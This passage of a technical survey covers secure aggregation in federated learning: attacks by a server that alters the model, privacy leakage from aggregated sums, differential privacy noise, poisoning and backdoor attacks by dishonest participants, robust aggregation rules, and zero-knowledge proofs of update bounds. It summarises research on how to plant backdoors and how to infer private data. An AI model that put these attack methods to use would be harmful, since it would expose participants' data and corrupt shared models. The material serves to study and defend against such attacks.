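The messages add up to 108, or 8 after wrapping around. This is the input 20 plus leftover masks that the server doesn't know, so it reveals nothing about the input. Binding the masks to the model defeats both gradient suppression and the canary gradient. But it doesn't alert participants to the attempt, and one honest participant with an outdated copy of the model would make the sum unusable for everyone.

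Sultan and colleagues instead use intermediate servers, which cloud companies could run. The main server gives them an authentication code for the new model, and they forward it to the participants. A participant that receives conflicting codes, or a code that doesn't match its model, stops taking part. This works if at least one intermediate server and two participants are honest. Each participant must also send a full-length masked update to every intermediate server, so using four intermediate servers would make the upload five times as large.

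Newer protocols are starting to include such checks. In *NOMAI* (2026), several committees hold the model's weights in secret-shared form. Before training, they combine the differences between their copies using random multipliers and stop unless the result is zero.

None of these checks detects an altered model if the server sends the same one to everyone, so they don't stop the attacks by Fowl and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, or the uniform version of LOKI. The checks also don't suit training in which participants are supposed to have different models. In asynchronous training, some participants work on older versions, and in other systems weaker devices train only part of the model. *Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) describes attacks on such partial models that work despite secure aggregation and reconstruct images almost perfectly from batches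 of up to 20.

If hospitals agree on the architecture and starting weights, and compute each new model themselves from a verified sum as described earlier, the server also can't choose the model they train on. The threats Bottoni and colleagues consider include tampering with the weights to weaken privacy.

### Withholding entries with too few contributors

Suimon and colleagues restrict what the server can see in the sum, rather than checking the model. Their protocol extends Flamingo and reveals an entry of the sum only if enough participants contributed a non-zero value to it. Participants add extra masks to their non-zero entries, and the committee releases these masks only for entries with enough contributors. The required number is raised to allow for colluders, who could falsely claim to have contributed.

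This defence works whether the server sends everyone the same model or different ones. It withholds the entries that gradient suppression isolates and those that LOKI keeps separate for each participant. It is less clearly effective against the basic attack by Fowl and colleagues, in which the server compares entries that many participants contribute to.

To save time, Suimon and colleagues protect only selected layers, which make up 5% to 40% of the update. Gradient suppression isolates the whole update, so the server would still obtain the unprotected layers. With 256 participants and updates of 5 million entries, protecting 10% of the entries added 1.6 seconds to a participant's computation and 6 seconds to the server's. Protecting 40% made a participant's computation take up to 6.4 times as long as in Flamingo.

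The protocol also reveals to the server which protected entries each participant changed. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small risk for data reconstruction and leave attacks that infer properties of the data to future work. But the canary gradient attack needs only this information. In a simple language model with separate weights for each word, the server could also learn which words a person typed, which ordinary secure aggregation would hide.

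Withholding entries can also make the model less accurate. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 participants, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point when everyone had similar data. When each participant had examples of only two of the ten digits and an entry needed 20 or 30 contributors, accuracy fell by up to five points.

### Whose flaw is it?

Pasquini and colleagues blame "incorrect usage of secure aggregation and lack of parameter validation", and the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) repeats this diagnosis. Sultan and colleagues instead describe SecAgg and its variants as vulnerable. Pasquini and colleagues are right in the narrow sense that SecAgg's theorems still hold, because they allow the server to learn the sum even if that sum is one person's update. But the protocol's designers intended it for federated learning, where the assumption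 that the server can't influence honest inputs is false. A participant who hears that the server sees "only the sum" would reasonably expect protection against this attack.

The answer matters mainly for deciding who should fix the problem. An aggregation library that receives only a vector can't determine which model the vector was computed from, so the training software has to supply the model or its hash before the library can bind the masks to it.

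Pasquini and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing implementations did not prevent gradient suppression, but they tested the attack on an ideal aggregator, not a deployed product. Sultan and colleagues reported in a 2025 comparison that Flamingo can detect inconsistent models, while SecAgg, SecAgg+ and two other protocols can't. The stages that Flower lists for its secure aggregation don't include comparing models either, although an application could add that step. This evidence is about protocols and frameworks, so it doesn't establish what the software on people's phones checks.

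Even a good check has limited value if the server's operator also writes the participants' app, because the operator could remove the check in the next update. The check can still stop an intruder who takes over the server, or an outside organisation that uses the service to train its own model. *All You Need Is Matplotlib* (2022), a post on the cleverhans research blog, concludes that federated learning can offer some privacy when combined with secure aggregation and added noise, provided that users trust the server enough.

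## What the sum itself reveals

A server that follows the protocol, sends everyone the same unaltered model and receives only the sum can still analyse that sum. For models of realistic size, the other updates hide surprisingly little of any single update, although people often assume that they act as noise and make one update among a hundred hard to make out.

### Telling two updates apart

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. Their server is given two candidate updates and must determine which one a participant submitted. It subtracts each candidate from the sum and checks which remainder looks more like a sum of everyone else's updates. To learn what such sums look like, it simulates training on similar data. In the experiments, it used 25,000 simulated updates to estimate the average of each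 entry and the correlations between entries.

In the first training round, 60, 70 or 90 of the 100 participants took part. On census records, with a model of 210 weights, the server could keep both of its error rates at about 0.5%. Ngo and colleagues cite a scale on which 7% already counts as no privacy. The server made fewer errors on handwritten digits, with a model of 7,850 weights. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 barely improved privacy.

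More weights make the server's task easier because every entry of the sum adds evidence. Suppose the two candidates differ in each entry by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The server learns almost nothing from a single entry, but over 10,000 independent entries the candidates are 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 standard deviations apart, and it almost never picks the wrong one.

Write Δ for this distance. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the server balances its two kinds of error, each has probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For updates of limited length, Ngo and colleagues show that the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart satisfy

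Δ ≥ 2·√(d/n)

with d weights and n other participants. Bringing Δ down to 1, where the server errs 31% of the time, takes at least 4d other participants. For a model with a million weights, that is four million people. Aggregating the model in small pieces doesn't help, because the server can combine the clues from all the pieces.

This test is harsh because the server knows both candidates exactly, and the researchers chose the most distinguishable pair they could find among thousands of simulated updates. A real server would rarely know that much, and the attack doesn't reconstruct anyone's photographs or notes. Still, a privacy guarantee should hold whatever the server already knows, and the sum alone doesn't provide one.

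Attackers can also test whether a person's data was used without knowing any update, because a result usually fits the people in the data slightly better than it fits others. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) includes such a test for a joint analysis by several institutions, measuring how closely the released result can reproduce a donor's profile. Secure aggregation can't rule out this attack, because the attacker needs only the result.

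### Leakage that shrinks as the group grows

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They measured how many bits of information the sum carries about one participant's update. If N participants each send one gradient computed on B examples, the leakage in one round is at most

(d\*/2)·log₂(N/(N − 1)) + C·d\*/((N − 1)·B)

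where d\* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary and C is a constant. The first term is the information that gets through Gaussian noise with N − 1 times the variance of the signal. The second allows for the fact that the other updates don't add up to exactly Gaussian noise. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the bound for T rounds is T times as large.

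The proof assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution and that the gradients have a convenient statistical form. The second assumption excludes networks with common non-smooth activation functions. In experiments that relaxed these assumptions, the leakage also fell as the group grew. With more than 20 participants, the estimated leakage in one round was below 5% of the information in a batch of 32 small colour photographs. Elkordy and colleagues made this estimate by training a neural network to detect dependence, a method that can miss some of the leakage.

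The two results are compatible, partly because leakage can fall as 1/N and still be more than enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that 32 photographs contain about 45,000 bits, so 5% is more than 2,000 bits, and choosing between two known candidates takes only one. With 90 participants and d\* = 7,850, the first term of the formula alone allows about 63 bits.

The other difference is that mutual information is an average over typical updates, while Ngo and colleagues looked for the worst pair. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the average misleads when everyone else's updates are zero in some entries, as with the rare surname in the earlier example. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, which is plausible for photographs of common objects. That assumption is less reassuring for typed text or medical records, where people often most want to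 hide the unusual entries.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) examines when other participants' updates could provide a formal privacy guarantee by themselves, and concludes that in practice participants have to add noise.

### Combining sums from many rounds

A server that sees the sums from different groups of participants can sometimes combine them to recover one participant's update. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 always send 5, 11 and 20, respectively. Participants 1 and 2 take part on Monday, 1 and 3 on Tuesday, and 2 and 3 on Wednesday, so the server receives 16, 25 and 31. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 10, which is twice participant 1's update.

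Real updates change from round to round, and these changes act as noise, so the server can only estimate each participant's average update. In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied a server that doesn't know who took part in which round. The server works this out from the sums and from device statistics, such as a report that a phone trained three times in the last ten rounds. In SecAgg the server already has the list of participants, so it can skip this step.

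Lam and colleagues recovered the full participation record of 1,024 participants from 2,048 rounds in which the artificial updates never changed. They also succeeded in most tests on an image classifier with 100 participants and 200 rounds. But in those tests the server kept sending the same model to keep the updates similar, and a participant who took part twice could notice the repetition. When the model trained normally, the method worked only if the updates were small, and it typically failed when the learning rate was ten times higher.

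The method also needs at least as many rounds as participants, and the groups have to change between rounds. Phones that take part once are fairly safe from it, because each one adds an unknown that appears in only one equation. Ten hospitals that join every round are also safe, since the server receives the same combination each time, but each absence gives it a new one. Participants are most exposed when the server repeatedly draws different groups from a moderately large pool.

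The server may not need a participant's whole update to infer something about their data. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) looked for one property, such as whether a participant had trained on a particular record. In each round, the server uses similar data of its own to train a detector that scores an update by taking a weighted sum of its entries. Applying the detector to the aggregate gives the total of the participants' scores, so the server has to solve for one number per participant instead of thousands or millions.

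This attack is completely passive, so the model trains normally. It assumes that the server knows who took part in each round, has data resembling the participants' and already has the record it is looking for. In the tests, 10 of 50 participants took part in each of 300 rounds, and five of the 50 had the record. Kerkouche and colleagues report F1 scores that peaked at 0.79 and 0.86 in two of the settings. A perfect F1 score is 1, and it falls when the attack fails to identify participants who had the record or accuses those who did not. Accusing everyone would score 0.18.

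The score fell when participants had more data and when the number of participants grew to 100 or 200. In some tests, each participant had only 25 or 50 images, so a single record influenced the update far more than one record in a hospital's database would.

### Noise that participants add together

Differential privacy limits all of these attacks at once. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of inputs that differ only in one participant's update, and for any set S of possible results,

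P(result in S, first inputs) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S, second inputs) + δ

Changing one update can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1 and about 1,100 times as likely when ε = 7, apart from the small allowance δ. On the census data, Ngo and colleagues found that the sum without added noise needed a δ above 0.1 even at ε = 7, which is too large to guarantee much privacy.

In distributed differential privacy, the participants create the noise themselves:

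1. Each participant clips its update, which means shrinking the whole vector if its length exceeds a limit c.
2. It adds random noise with variance σ²/n to every entry, where n is the number of participants.
3. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum, in which the n shares of noise add up to variance σ².

Suppose the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 30 and there are 900 participants. Each participant adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, because the 900 variances of 1 add up to 900, which is 30². If the server could see individual updates, each participant would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 30 to protect its own update, and the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of 900. Secure aggregation thus makes the result 30 times more precise at the same privacy level. However, privacy then depends on the protocol, because a server that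 isolates one update finds only that participant's small share of the noise on it.

With clipping, two updates are at most 2c apart, however large the model, so Δ is at most 2c/σ. If σ = 20c, then Δ is at most 0.1 and the server errs at least 48% of the time, which is close to guessing. Δ grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds with the same participant it can reach 1, and the error rate can fall to 31%. By the conversion formula that Sedimo and colleagues use, Δ = 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

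### Rounding

Masks work on whole numbers, so the noise must also be whole numbers. In Sedimo and colleagues' protocol for statistical queries, each participant scales and truncates its values, then adds noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The sum of the participants' noise is only approximately discrete Gaussian, and the privacy proof has to account for the small difference.

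Cutting off fractions erases small entries. At a scale of 1,000, the entry 0.0004 becomes 0.4 and then 0. Random rounding avoids this by turning 0.4 into 1 in 40% of cases and into 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. But it can make a clipped update longer than c. If each of a million entries grows by almost one unit, the vector can become nearly 1,000 units longer, and the noise must be large enough to cover the extra length. A finer scale reduces this effect but requires more bits per entry. The range R must also be large enough to hold the noise.

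### When some of the noise is missing

When participants drop out, the sum loses their noise. If a third of the 900 drop out, the remaining 600 shares have a total variance of 600 instead of 900. The standard deviation falls from 30 to 24.5, or √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 of the target.

The usual correction, which Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Stateful Aggregation*, apply to corrupted participants, is to plan for a missing fraction γ and give each share the variance

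σ² / (n·(1 − γ))

For γ = 1/3, each share has variance 1.5 instead of 1, so 600 shares reach the target variance of 900. If all 900 participants contribute, the sum of their shares has a standard deviation of 36.7, about 22% more than the 30 needed.

The next table continues the example with σ = 20c and 100 rounds. The error rate is how often the server is wrong when it tries to tell two updates apart, without the correction.

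| Noise shares missing | Standard deviation relative to target | Server's error rate | Correction to each share's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 31% | × 1 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 30% | × 1.11 |
| One third | 0.82 | 27% | × 1.5 |
| Half | 0.71 | 24% | × 2 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 6% | × 10 |

If a third of the participants add no noise, ε rises from about 5.3 to 6.6. The privacy guarantee weakens gradually at first, but is nearly worthless if only a few participants add noise.

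Dishonest participants can leave out their noise. The server can't see this in the masked messages, and the sum becomes slightly more accurate, so nobody is likely to complain. Participants who collude with the server count as missing even if they add their noise correctly, because they can tell the server what to subtract. The fraction γ therefore has to cover both dropouts and dishonest participants, including any that the server has invented. None of them can cancel the honest participants' noise, because they don't know it.

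### What the server can count

Many designs choose participants at random so that they can add less noise. Not knowing whether someone took part in a round makes it harder for an attacker to learn about that person. In SecAgg, the server has a list of the participants, so designs that use it can't count on this protection against the server.

Hiding participants' names isn't quite enough, because the standard privacy calculations also assume that nobody sees how many people took part, and a server can count the messages it adds. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) point out this problem in *Counting on Dummies* and propose mixing in a random number of dummy contributions, which consist of zeros and a share of noise. In their tests, the increase in privacy loss fell below 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the group size, or roughly 32 dummies for groups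 of about 1,000. The messages have to be anonymous so that the server can't tell dummies from real contributions.

### What the noise does to accuracy

Elkordy and colleagues also tried adding noise. With 1,000 participants and ε = 10, a simple digit classifier was right less than half the time, compared with over 90% when there was almost no noise. This result exaggerates how much accuracy must be lost to protect each participant, because they clipped the aggregated update to length 1 and added enough noise to hide all of it. By their formula, the noise vector was about 34 times as long as the clipped update. Hiding one participant's update takes much less noise. If each participant clips its own update to length 1, the same noise can be added to the sum, and dividing by the number of participants makes it 1,000 times smaller in the average.

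Large groups therefore help more when participants add noise than when they rely on one another's updates. For a fixed σ, doubling the group halves the noise in the average. Larger models need more noise in total, because every entry needs its own. At σ = 20c, the noise vector for a million weights has a length of about 20,000c, while the sum of 1,000 participants' updates has a length of at most 1,000c. Training can still make progress because the noise partly averages out over many rounds, but it is unlikely to succeed for small groups of hospitals at this noise level.

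Google used a stricter privacy guarantee, with ε = 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in 2025. It found the model comparable to models trained without such protection about five years earlier. Google held the data and added the noise centrally, and the guarantee covers a single text sequence of 1,024 tokens. Protecting everything a participant contributes would generally require more noise or a larger group.

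In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), participants add noise to their updates and then split them among several servers. The paper reports substantially higher accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting an update doesn't change its noise, so such a gain must come from adding less noise.

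### Noise that cancels across rounds

When each round adds independent noise, the errors in the model accumulate. After 1,000 rounds, the total noise has 1,000 times the variance of one round's noise, or about 32 times the standard deviation. Newer training methods use correlated noise, where each round's noise partly cancels that of earlier rounds. In a classic scheme of this kind, the variance grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The designer has to choose the pattern carefully, because cancelling all the old noise in every round would leave early updates exposed in many later results.

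Ordinary secure aggregation can't do this, because Monday's noise is the sum of shares from phones that may never return, and nobody knows the total. If the server kept a readable copy of the noise for later use, it could subtract it from Monday's result and obtain the exact sum of the updates.

Ball and colleagues solve this with secure stateful aggregation, in which the server stores sums from earlier rounds in encrypted form. Each group of participants holds the key in pieces and passes it to the next group. The encryption allows addition, so the server can combine the stored sums with new contributions in an agreed pattern, and the current group helps it decrypt only the result. For example, the server can subtract part of Monday's noise from Tuesday's sum without seeing that noise on its own.

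Each group must know the public keys of the next two, so the server must arrange participants in advance. The security proof covers an honest-but-curious server and honest-but-curious participants. Ball and colleagues suspect that the protocol also withstands malicious parties, given registered keys and a reliable way to choose participants, but they have not proved it, and they call these conditions big assumptions when the server itself is malicious. Google already trains its keyboard model with correlated noise, but its participants must trust the server to add that noise.

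## What dishonest participants can do when updates are hidden

Some participants may want to harm the training, and the masks or encryption that hide honest updates from the server also hide theirs. These participants can have three different aims.

A dishonest participant may try to stop the protocol so that the server gets no sum. Cryptography can deal with this directly, because a robust protocol, as defined earlier, gives an honest server a sum even if some participants send malformed messages.

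Dishonest participants can also distort the sum of the updates so that the model gets worse for everyone. Participants can prove cryptographically that their hidden updates lie within agreed bounds, but a dishonest participant can still choose the most harmful update that the bounds allow.

The third aim is to plant a behaviour, called a backdoor, in a model that otherwise works normally. For example, an image classifier might label every purple car as a bird. Cryptography cannot directly prevent this. Even a proof that a participant had trained correctly would not rule out manipulated training data.

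Distortion can be hard to recognise, unlike a stopped protocol, which is obvious at once. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that 85% was possible. A backdoor may not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### How far one participant can move the average

Suppose 99 honest participants submit 0.01 for one entry of the update and one dishonest participant submits −100. The sum is 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, so the mean is about −0.99. The dishonest participant has reversed the sign of the mean and made its magnitude about 99 times as large.

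Masking does not stop a participant from submitting oversized entries, because the range R has to hold the sum of everyone's entries. With 1,024 participants and 16-bit entries, R is 1,024 times as wide as the range of an honest entry, and one participant can use all of it.

Now suppose that every value must lie within 0.05 of zero. The worst that the dishonest participant can submit is −0.05, which gives a sum of 0.94 and a mean of 0.0094. If a fraction γ of the participants submit −0.05, the mean is

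0.01·(1 − γ) − 0.05·γ = 0.01 − 0.06·γ

| Dishonest participants | Mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0094 |
| 10% | 0.0040 |
| One sixth | 0 |
| 30% | −0.0080 |

The influence of dishonest participants grows in proportion to their share of the group. They can reverse the sign of the aggregate with far less than a majority, because the bound on each participant's value is five times the typical honest value. A tighter bound would weaken them, but it would also cut off honest participants whose data are unusual.

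In federated averaging, each participant multiplies its update by its number of training examples, and under secure aggregation the server can't see that number. A participant with 100 examples could claim a million. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, prevents this by giving every update the same weight.

### Rules that compare updates

If the server could see the individual values, it could ignore the −100. Many robust aggregation rules do this automatically. The median takes the middle value of each entry, which is 0.01 in the example. The trimmed mean drops an agreed number of the highest and lowest values before averaging, and also gives 0.01. Krum compares whole updates and selects the one closest to most of the others.

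All of these rules need the individual updates, not just their sum. For example, the values 1, 2 and 9 add up to 12, and so do 3, 4 and 5, but their medians are 2 and 4. A server that knows only the total therefore can't work out the median.

Participants could compute the median with more general cryptography that reveals nothing else. But comparing hidden numbers takes much more computation than adding them, and Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, consider the overhead impractical for real training. Several servers can also divide the work if they don't collude. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues still say it is unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, are compatible with existing secure aggregation.

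The geometric median comes closest to being compatible with secure aggregation. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and the server can approximate it by repeatedly taking weighted averages that give less weight to updates far from the current estimate. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* reported that a handful of secure sums was enough for this. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a method of this kind works well even under severe corruption.

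However, the server can't see the distances, so participants compute their own weights. Velicheti and colleagues object that the method relies on dishonest participants following the protocol over several rounds, and note that its inventors don't claim it withstands participants who break the rules. The method can therefore help against a hospital with mislabelled records, but not against one running altered software.

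Robust rules have weaknesses even when the server sees every update. They rely on honest updates being similar, but according to Dang and colleagues, honest updates look like outliers when participants have very different data. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of models trained with several rules on photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

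In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 federated learning platforms. Seven list secure aggregation, three list a robust aggregation rule, and only IBM FL and Flower list both.

### Backdoors in hidden updates

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that when nothing limited participants' updates, a single attacker selected in one round could give the joint model a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough for a backdoor that worked half the time. If attackers could only change their training data, it took 400 of them to achieve the same effect.

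Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that secure aggregation makes these attacks easier, because the server can neither spot an unusual update nor trace it to its sender. They also found that their own attack became more effective when the server used Krum, a defense meant to stop dishonest participants.

The attackers relied on updates large enough to survive averaging with everyone else's, and a size limit prevents such updates. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest update sizes almost eliminated attacks of this kind. They recommend size limits as a first line of defence, but say more sophisticated attacks can evade them.

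An update of ordinary size can still carry a backdoor because honest participants' updates barely counteract it. Those updates tend to correct the model if it gets worse at its main task. But if the backdoor changes the model's answer for purple cars, honest participants may have no purple cars in their data, so their training does little to correct it.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, measured how a backdoor's success rate depends on the number of attackers. They trained image classifiers with 100 participants, and the server selected ten of them at random in each round. The attackers could take part for 200 rounds and did not enlarge their updates. Using four attackers instead of one raised the success rate by 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points, depending on the test. With 14 attackers, the increase over one attacker was up to 83.4 points.

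In a separate test with enlarged updates, one attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who contributed once each. The number of poisoned updates in the sum therefore mattered most. The main tests didn't limit update size, so they don't show how many of the poisoned updates would have passed a strict limit.

Chen and colleagues found more variation in how well backdoors worked. They also used 100 participants and random selection, with 1% to 10% of participants dishonest, but added uneven data and unreliable devices. Several backdoors still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. On one tabular dataset, one attack remained effective while three others mostly failed. On another, an attack reached a high success rate only when the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which would reveal the attack.

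In those tests, adding attackers didn't always strengthen the attack, whereas it did in every run by Lian and colleagues. The difference may partly be chance, since Lian and colleagues kept the data and selection order the same when adding attackers. Both studies support the conclusion that a few per cent of participants can plant a backdoor without enlarging their updates, though not reliably in every model.

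*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a worst-case attacker that knows the server's defence and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. With 20 participants, four or fewer attackers, sometimes only one, could break each of the 13 defences tested, including some that limited the influence of each update. Real attackers would find this harder under secure aggregation, which hides the honest updates from them as well as from the server.

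Fenaux and colleagues explain the failures by how far a poisoned update lies from the honest average. Outlier detection and size limits stop updates far from the average, while briefly retraining the merged model on clean data removes backdoors introduced by updates close to it. An attacker facing only one of these defences can choose a distance at which it fails, so Fenaux and colleagues combine them. Three of their combinations withstood every attack in the tests.

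When updates are hidden, the server can still retrain the merged model if it can read the model and has some clean data (2,000 examples in one test). But all three successful combinations also inspect individual updates, which the server can no longer do. *BaFFLe* (2020) avoids this inspection by using participants' feedback on the merged model, so secure aggregation can stay on, but some of that feedback may come from dishonest participants.

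### Summing within small groups

A common compromise is to hide updates within small groups and compare the groups. In SHARE, by Velicheti and colleagues, the server assigns participants to random groups and uses secure aggregation to obtain each group's average. It then applies a robust rule to these averages.

If the 100 participants in the example form 20 groups of five, 19 groups average 0.01 and one averages about −20. The median of these averages is 0.01, so the server ignores the dishonest value, but it also ignores the four honest values in the same group.

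One dishonest participant can corrupt the average of its whole group, so a system with larger groups tolerates fewer dishonest participants. Velicheti and colleagues tested 60 participants, 12 of whom trained on false labels. With groups of three, the trimmed mean and Krum reached about the same accuracy as without an attack, but accuracy fell as the groups grew. A rule that checked the group averages against the server's own test data worked for every group size.

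The median works only if more than half of the groups are free of dishonest participants. A random group of k people is free of them with probability (1 − γ)^k, which limits the group size:

| Dishonest participants | Largest group size at which most groups are honest |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 692 |
| 1% | 68 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 3 |

Better protection against dishonest participants therefore means less privacy for honest ones. If 20% of participants collude with the server, an honest participant in a group of three has a 4% chance in each round that both other members are colluders. After 17 rounds, there is about a 50% chance that the server has seen at least one of that participant's updates.

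Differential privacy also requires more total noise when groups are small, because every group's sum needs its own noise. In the earlier example, 900 participants together added noise with a standard deviation of 30 to a single sum. If they formed 300 groups of three and each group's sum needed that much noise, the total would have noise with a standard deviation of about 520.

SHARE can also regroup participants and repeat the process with the same updates, which gives honest updates from a spoiled group another chance. But this can expose those updates completely, because the server can combine the sums of overlapping groups, as in the earlier example with three pairs. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of exposure approaches 1 as the number of regroupings grows, though they often got good results with a single grouping.

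*Giskard* (2026) describes revealing group averages as an inherent privacy leak. Designers still reveal them because the approach works with existing protocols and almost any robust rule. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) uses groups of four or five in a simulated system that adds updates with entangled quantum states. *SAFELearning* (2021) combines random groups with revealing part of the parameters, so that the server can look for backdoors.

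### How many devices can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that much of this research assumes implausibly powerful attackers. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the participants would control 250 million phones. They would have to buy phones for about $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones or take over a popular app, then avoid detection and keep up with every change to the training software. Such an attacker could probably earn more from bank fraud, and an insider with that much access might control the server too.

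Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider at most 0.1% of devices realistic for attackers who only change training data, and 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and change the updates themselves. They measured the damage to accuracy at these levels with plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% change their data | 0.01% change their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
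| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. The results for altered data support this, but a ten-point loss of accuracy caused by one device in 10,000 is serious. The case for simple defences is stronger. With a size limit or another robust rule, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most tests, even when 1% of participants were dishonest. Unlike the median, a size limit can still be used when secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

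Choosing each round's participants at random also limits attackers. If 0.01% of devices are dishonest, a round of 50 includes one only about once in 200 rounds, which gives honest updates time to repair the damage. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control about 70 of 100 participants to hold at least four of the ten places in almost every round.

This reply to the attack research is convincing for attacks that reduce the general accuracy of models trained on phones, but it doesn't settle the question of backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test. In the 2018 backdoor experiment, the eight attackers also made up 0.01% of the 80,000 participants, although a limit on the size of updates would have hindered them.

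The cost of an attack would not deter everyone either. In a population of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million at the price given above, plus the engineers' salaries. The argument also assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. A protocol like Willow, which doesn't require participants to register keys, would need some other way to do this.

Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professionally maintained software to make altered updates from institutions unlikely. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) warns that the dishonest share may be higher in small groups. In a group of ten hospitals, one hacked hospital is 10% of the participants, a thousand times the share assumed for hacked phones, and it takes part in every round.

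## Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A server can enforce a size limit on updates it can't read if each participant proves in zero knowledge that its update respects the limit. This is called input validation. Combined with a protocol that finishes even if some participants cheat, it gives the disruption resistance defined earlier.

Most systems support limits on two norms of an update. The L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, the update (3, −4, 12) has an L∞ norm of 12 and an L2 norm of √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13.

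L2 and L∞ limits can each block updates that the other allows. An L2 limit of 1 allows an update whose only nonzero entry is 1. An L∞ limit of 0.05 blocks that update but allows one with a million entries of 0.05, which has an L2 norm of 50.

### Committing to an update

The participant first fixes its update with a commitment, which hides the value from everyone else and prevents the participant from changing it later.

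The systems below mostly use Pedersen commitments. Everyone knows two elements G and H of a mathematical group. To commit to a value v, the participant picks a random number r and publishes G^v · H^r. In a small example, G = 2, H = 3, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Committing to 5 with r = 4 gives 2^5 · 3^4 = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16. Committing to 7 with r = 1 gives 2^7 · 3 = 384, which also leaves 16, so 16 doesn't reveal whether the value is 5 or 7.

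In a group this small, the participant could find the second solution and claim to have committed to 7. In a real group this is infeasible for anyone who doesn't know which power of G equals H.

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. A participant can also commit to a whole update at once by using a separate G for each entry, and the commitment is 256 bits however long the update is.

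### Proving the bound

In the *RoFL* (2021) system, a participant commits to each entry of the update separately and proves that it lies in the permitted range. For an L2 limit, the participant also commits to the square of each entry. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) note in *ACORN* that for 262,000 entries this requires sending 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as the unprotected update.

ACORN needs only a few commitments for the whole update. Suppose every entry x must be a whole number from 0 to 10. For each entry, the participant finds three whole numbers u, v and w with

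(2x − 10)² + u² + v² + w² = 101

For x = 7 this works with 9, 2 and 0, because 16 + 81 + 4 + 0 = 101. A theorem about sums of three squares guarantees a solution for every permitted entry. For x = 12 there is no solution, because 14² = 196 already exceeds 101 and adding squares can't reduce it.

The cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around, which a cheating participant can exploit. If it wraps around at 1,009, then 14² + 29² + 8² + 3² = 1,110 counts as 101, and the forbidden entry 12 passes the check. The participant must therefore also show that all four numbers are below about 16, so that their squares can't add up to 1,009 or more.

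This still requires a range proof, but for a much looser range. In real systems the arithmetic wraps around at more than 2^250, while the entries have perhaps 16 bits, so a rough test is enough. The participant computes 128 random combinations of its numbers, adding some, subtracting others and leaving out about half. It reveals these totals masked with added random numbers. If any of the hidden numbers is far too large, each total has at least a 50% chance of exposing it, so the chance of passing all 128 tests is at most 2^−128.

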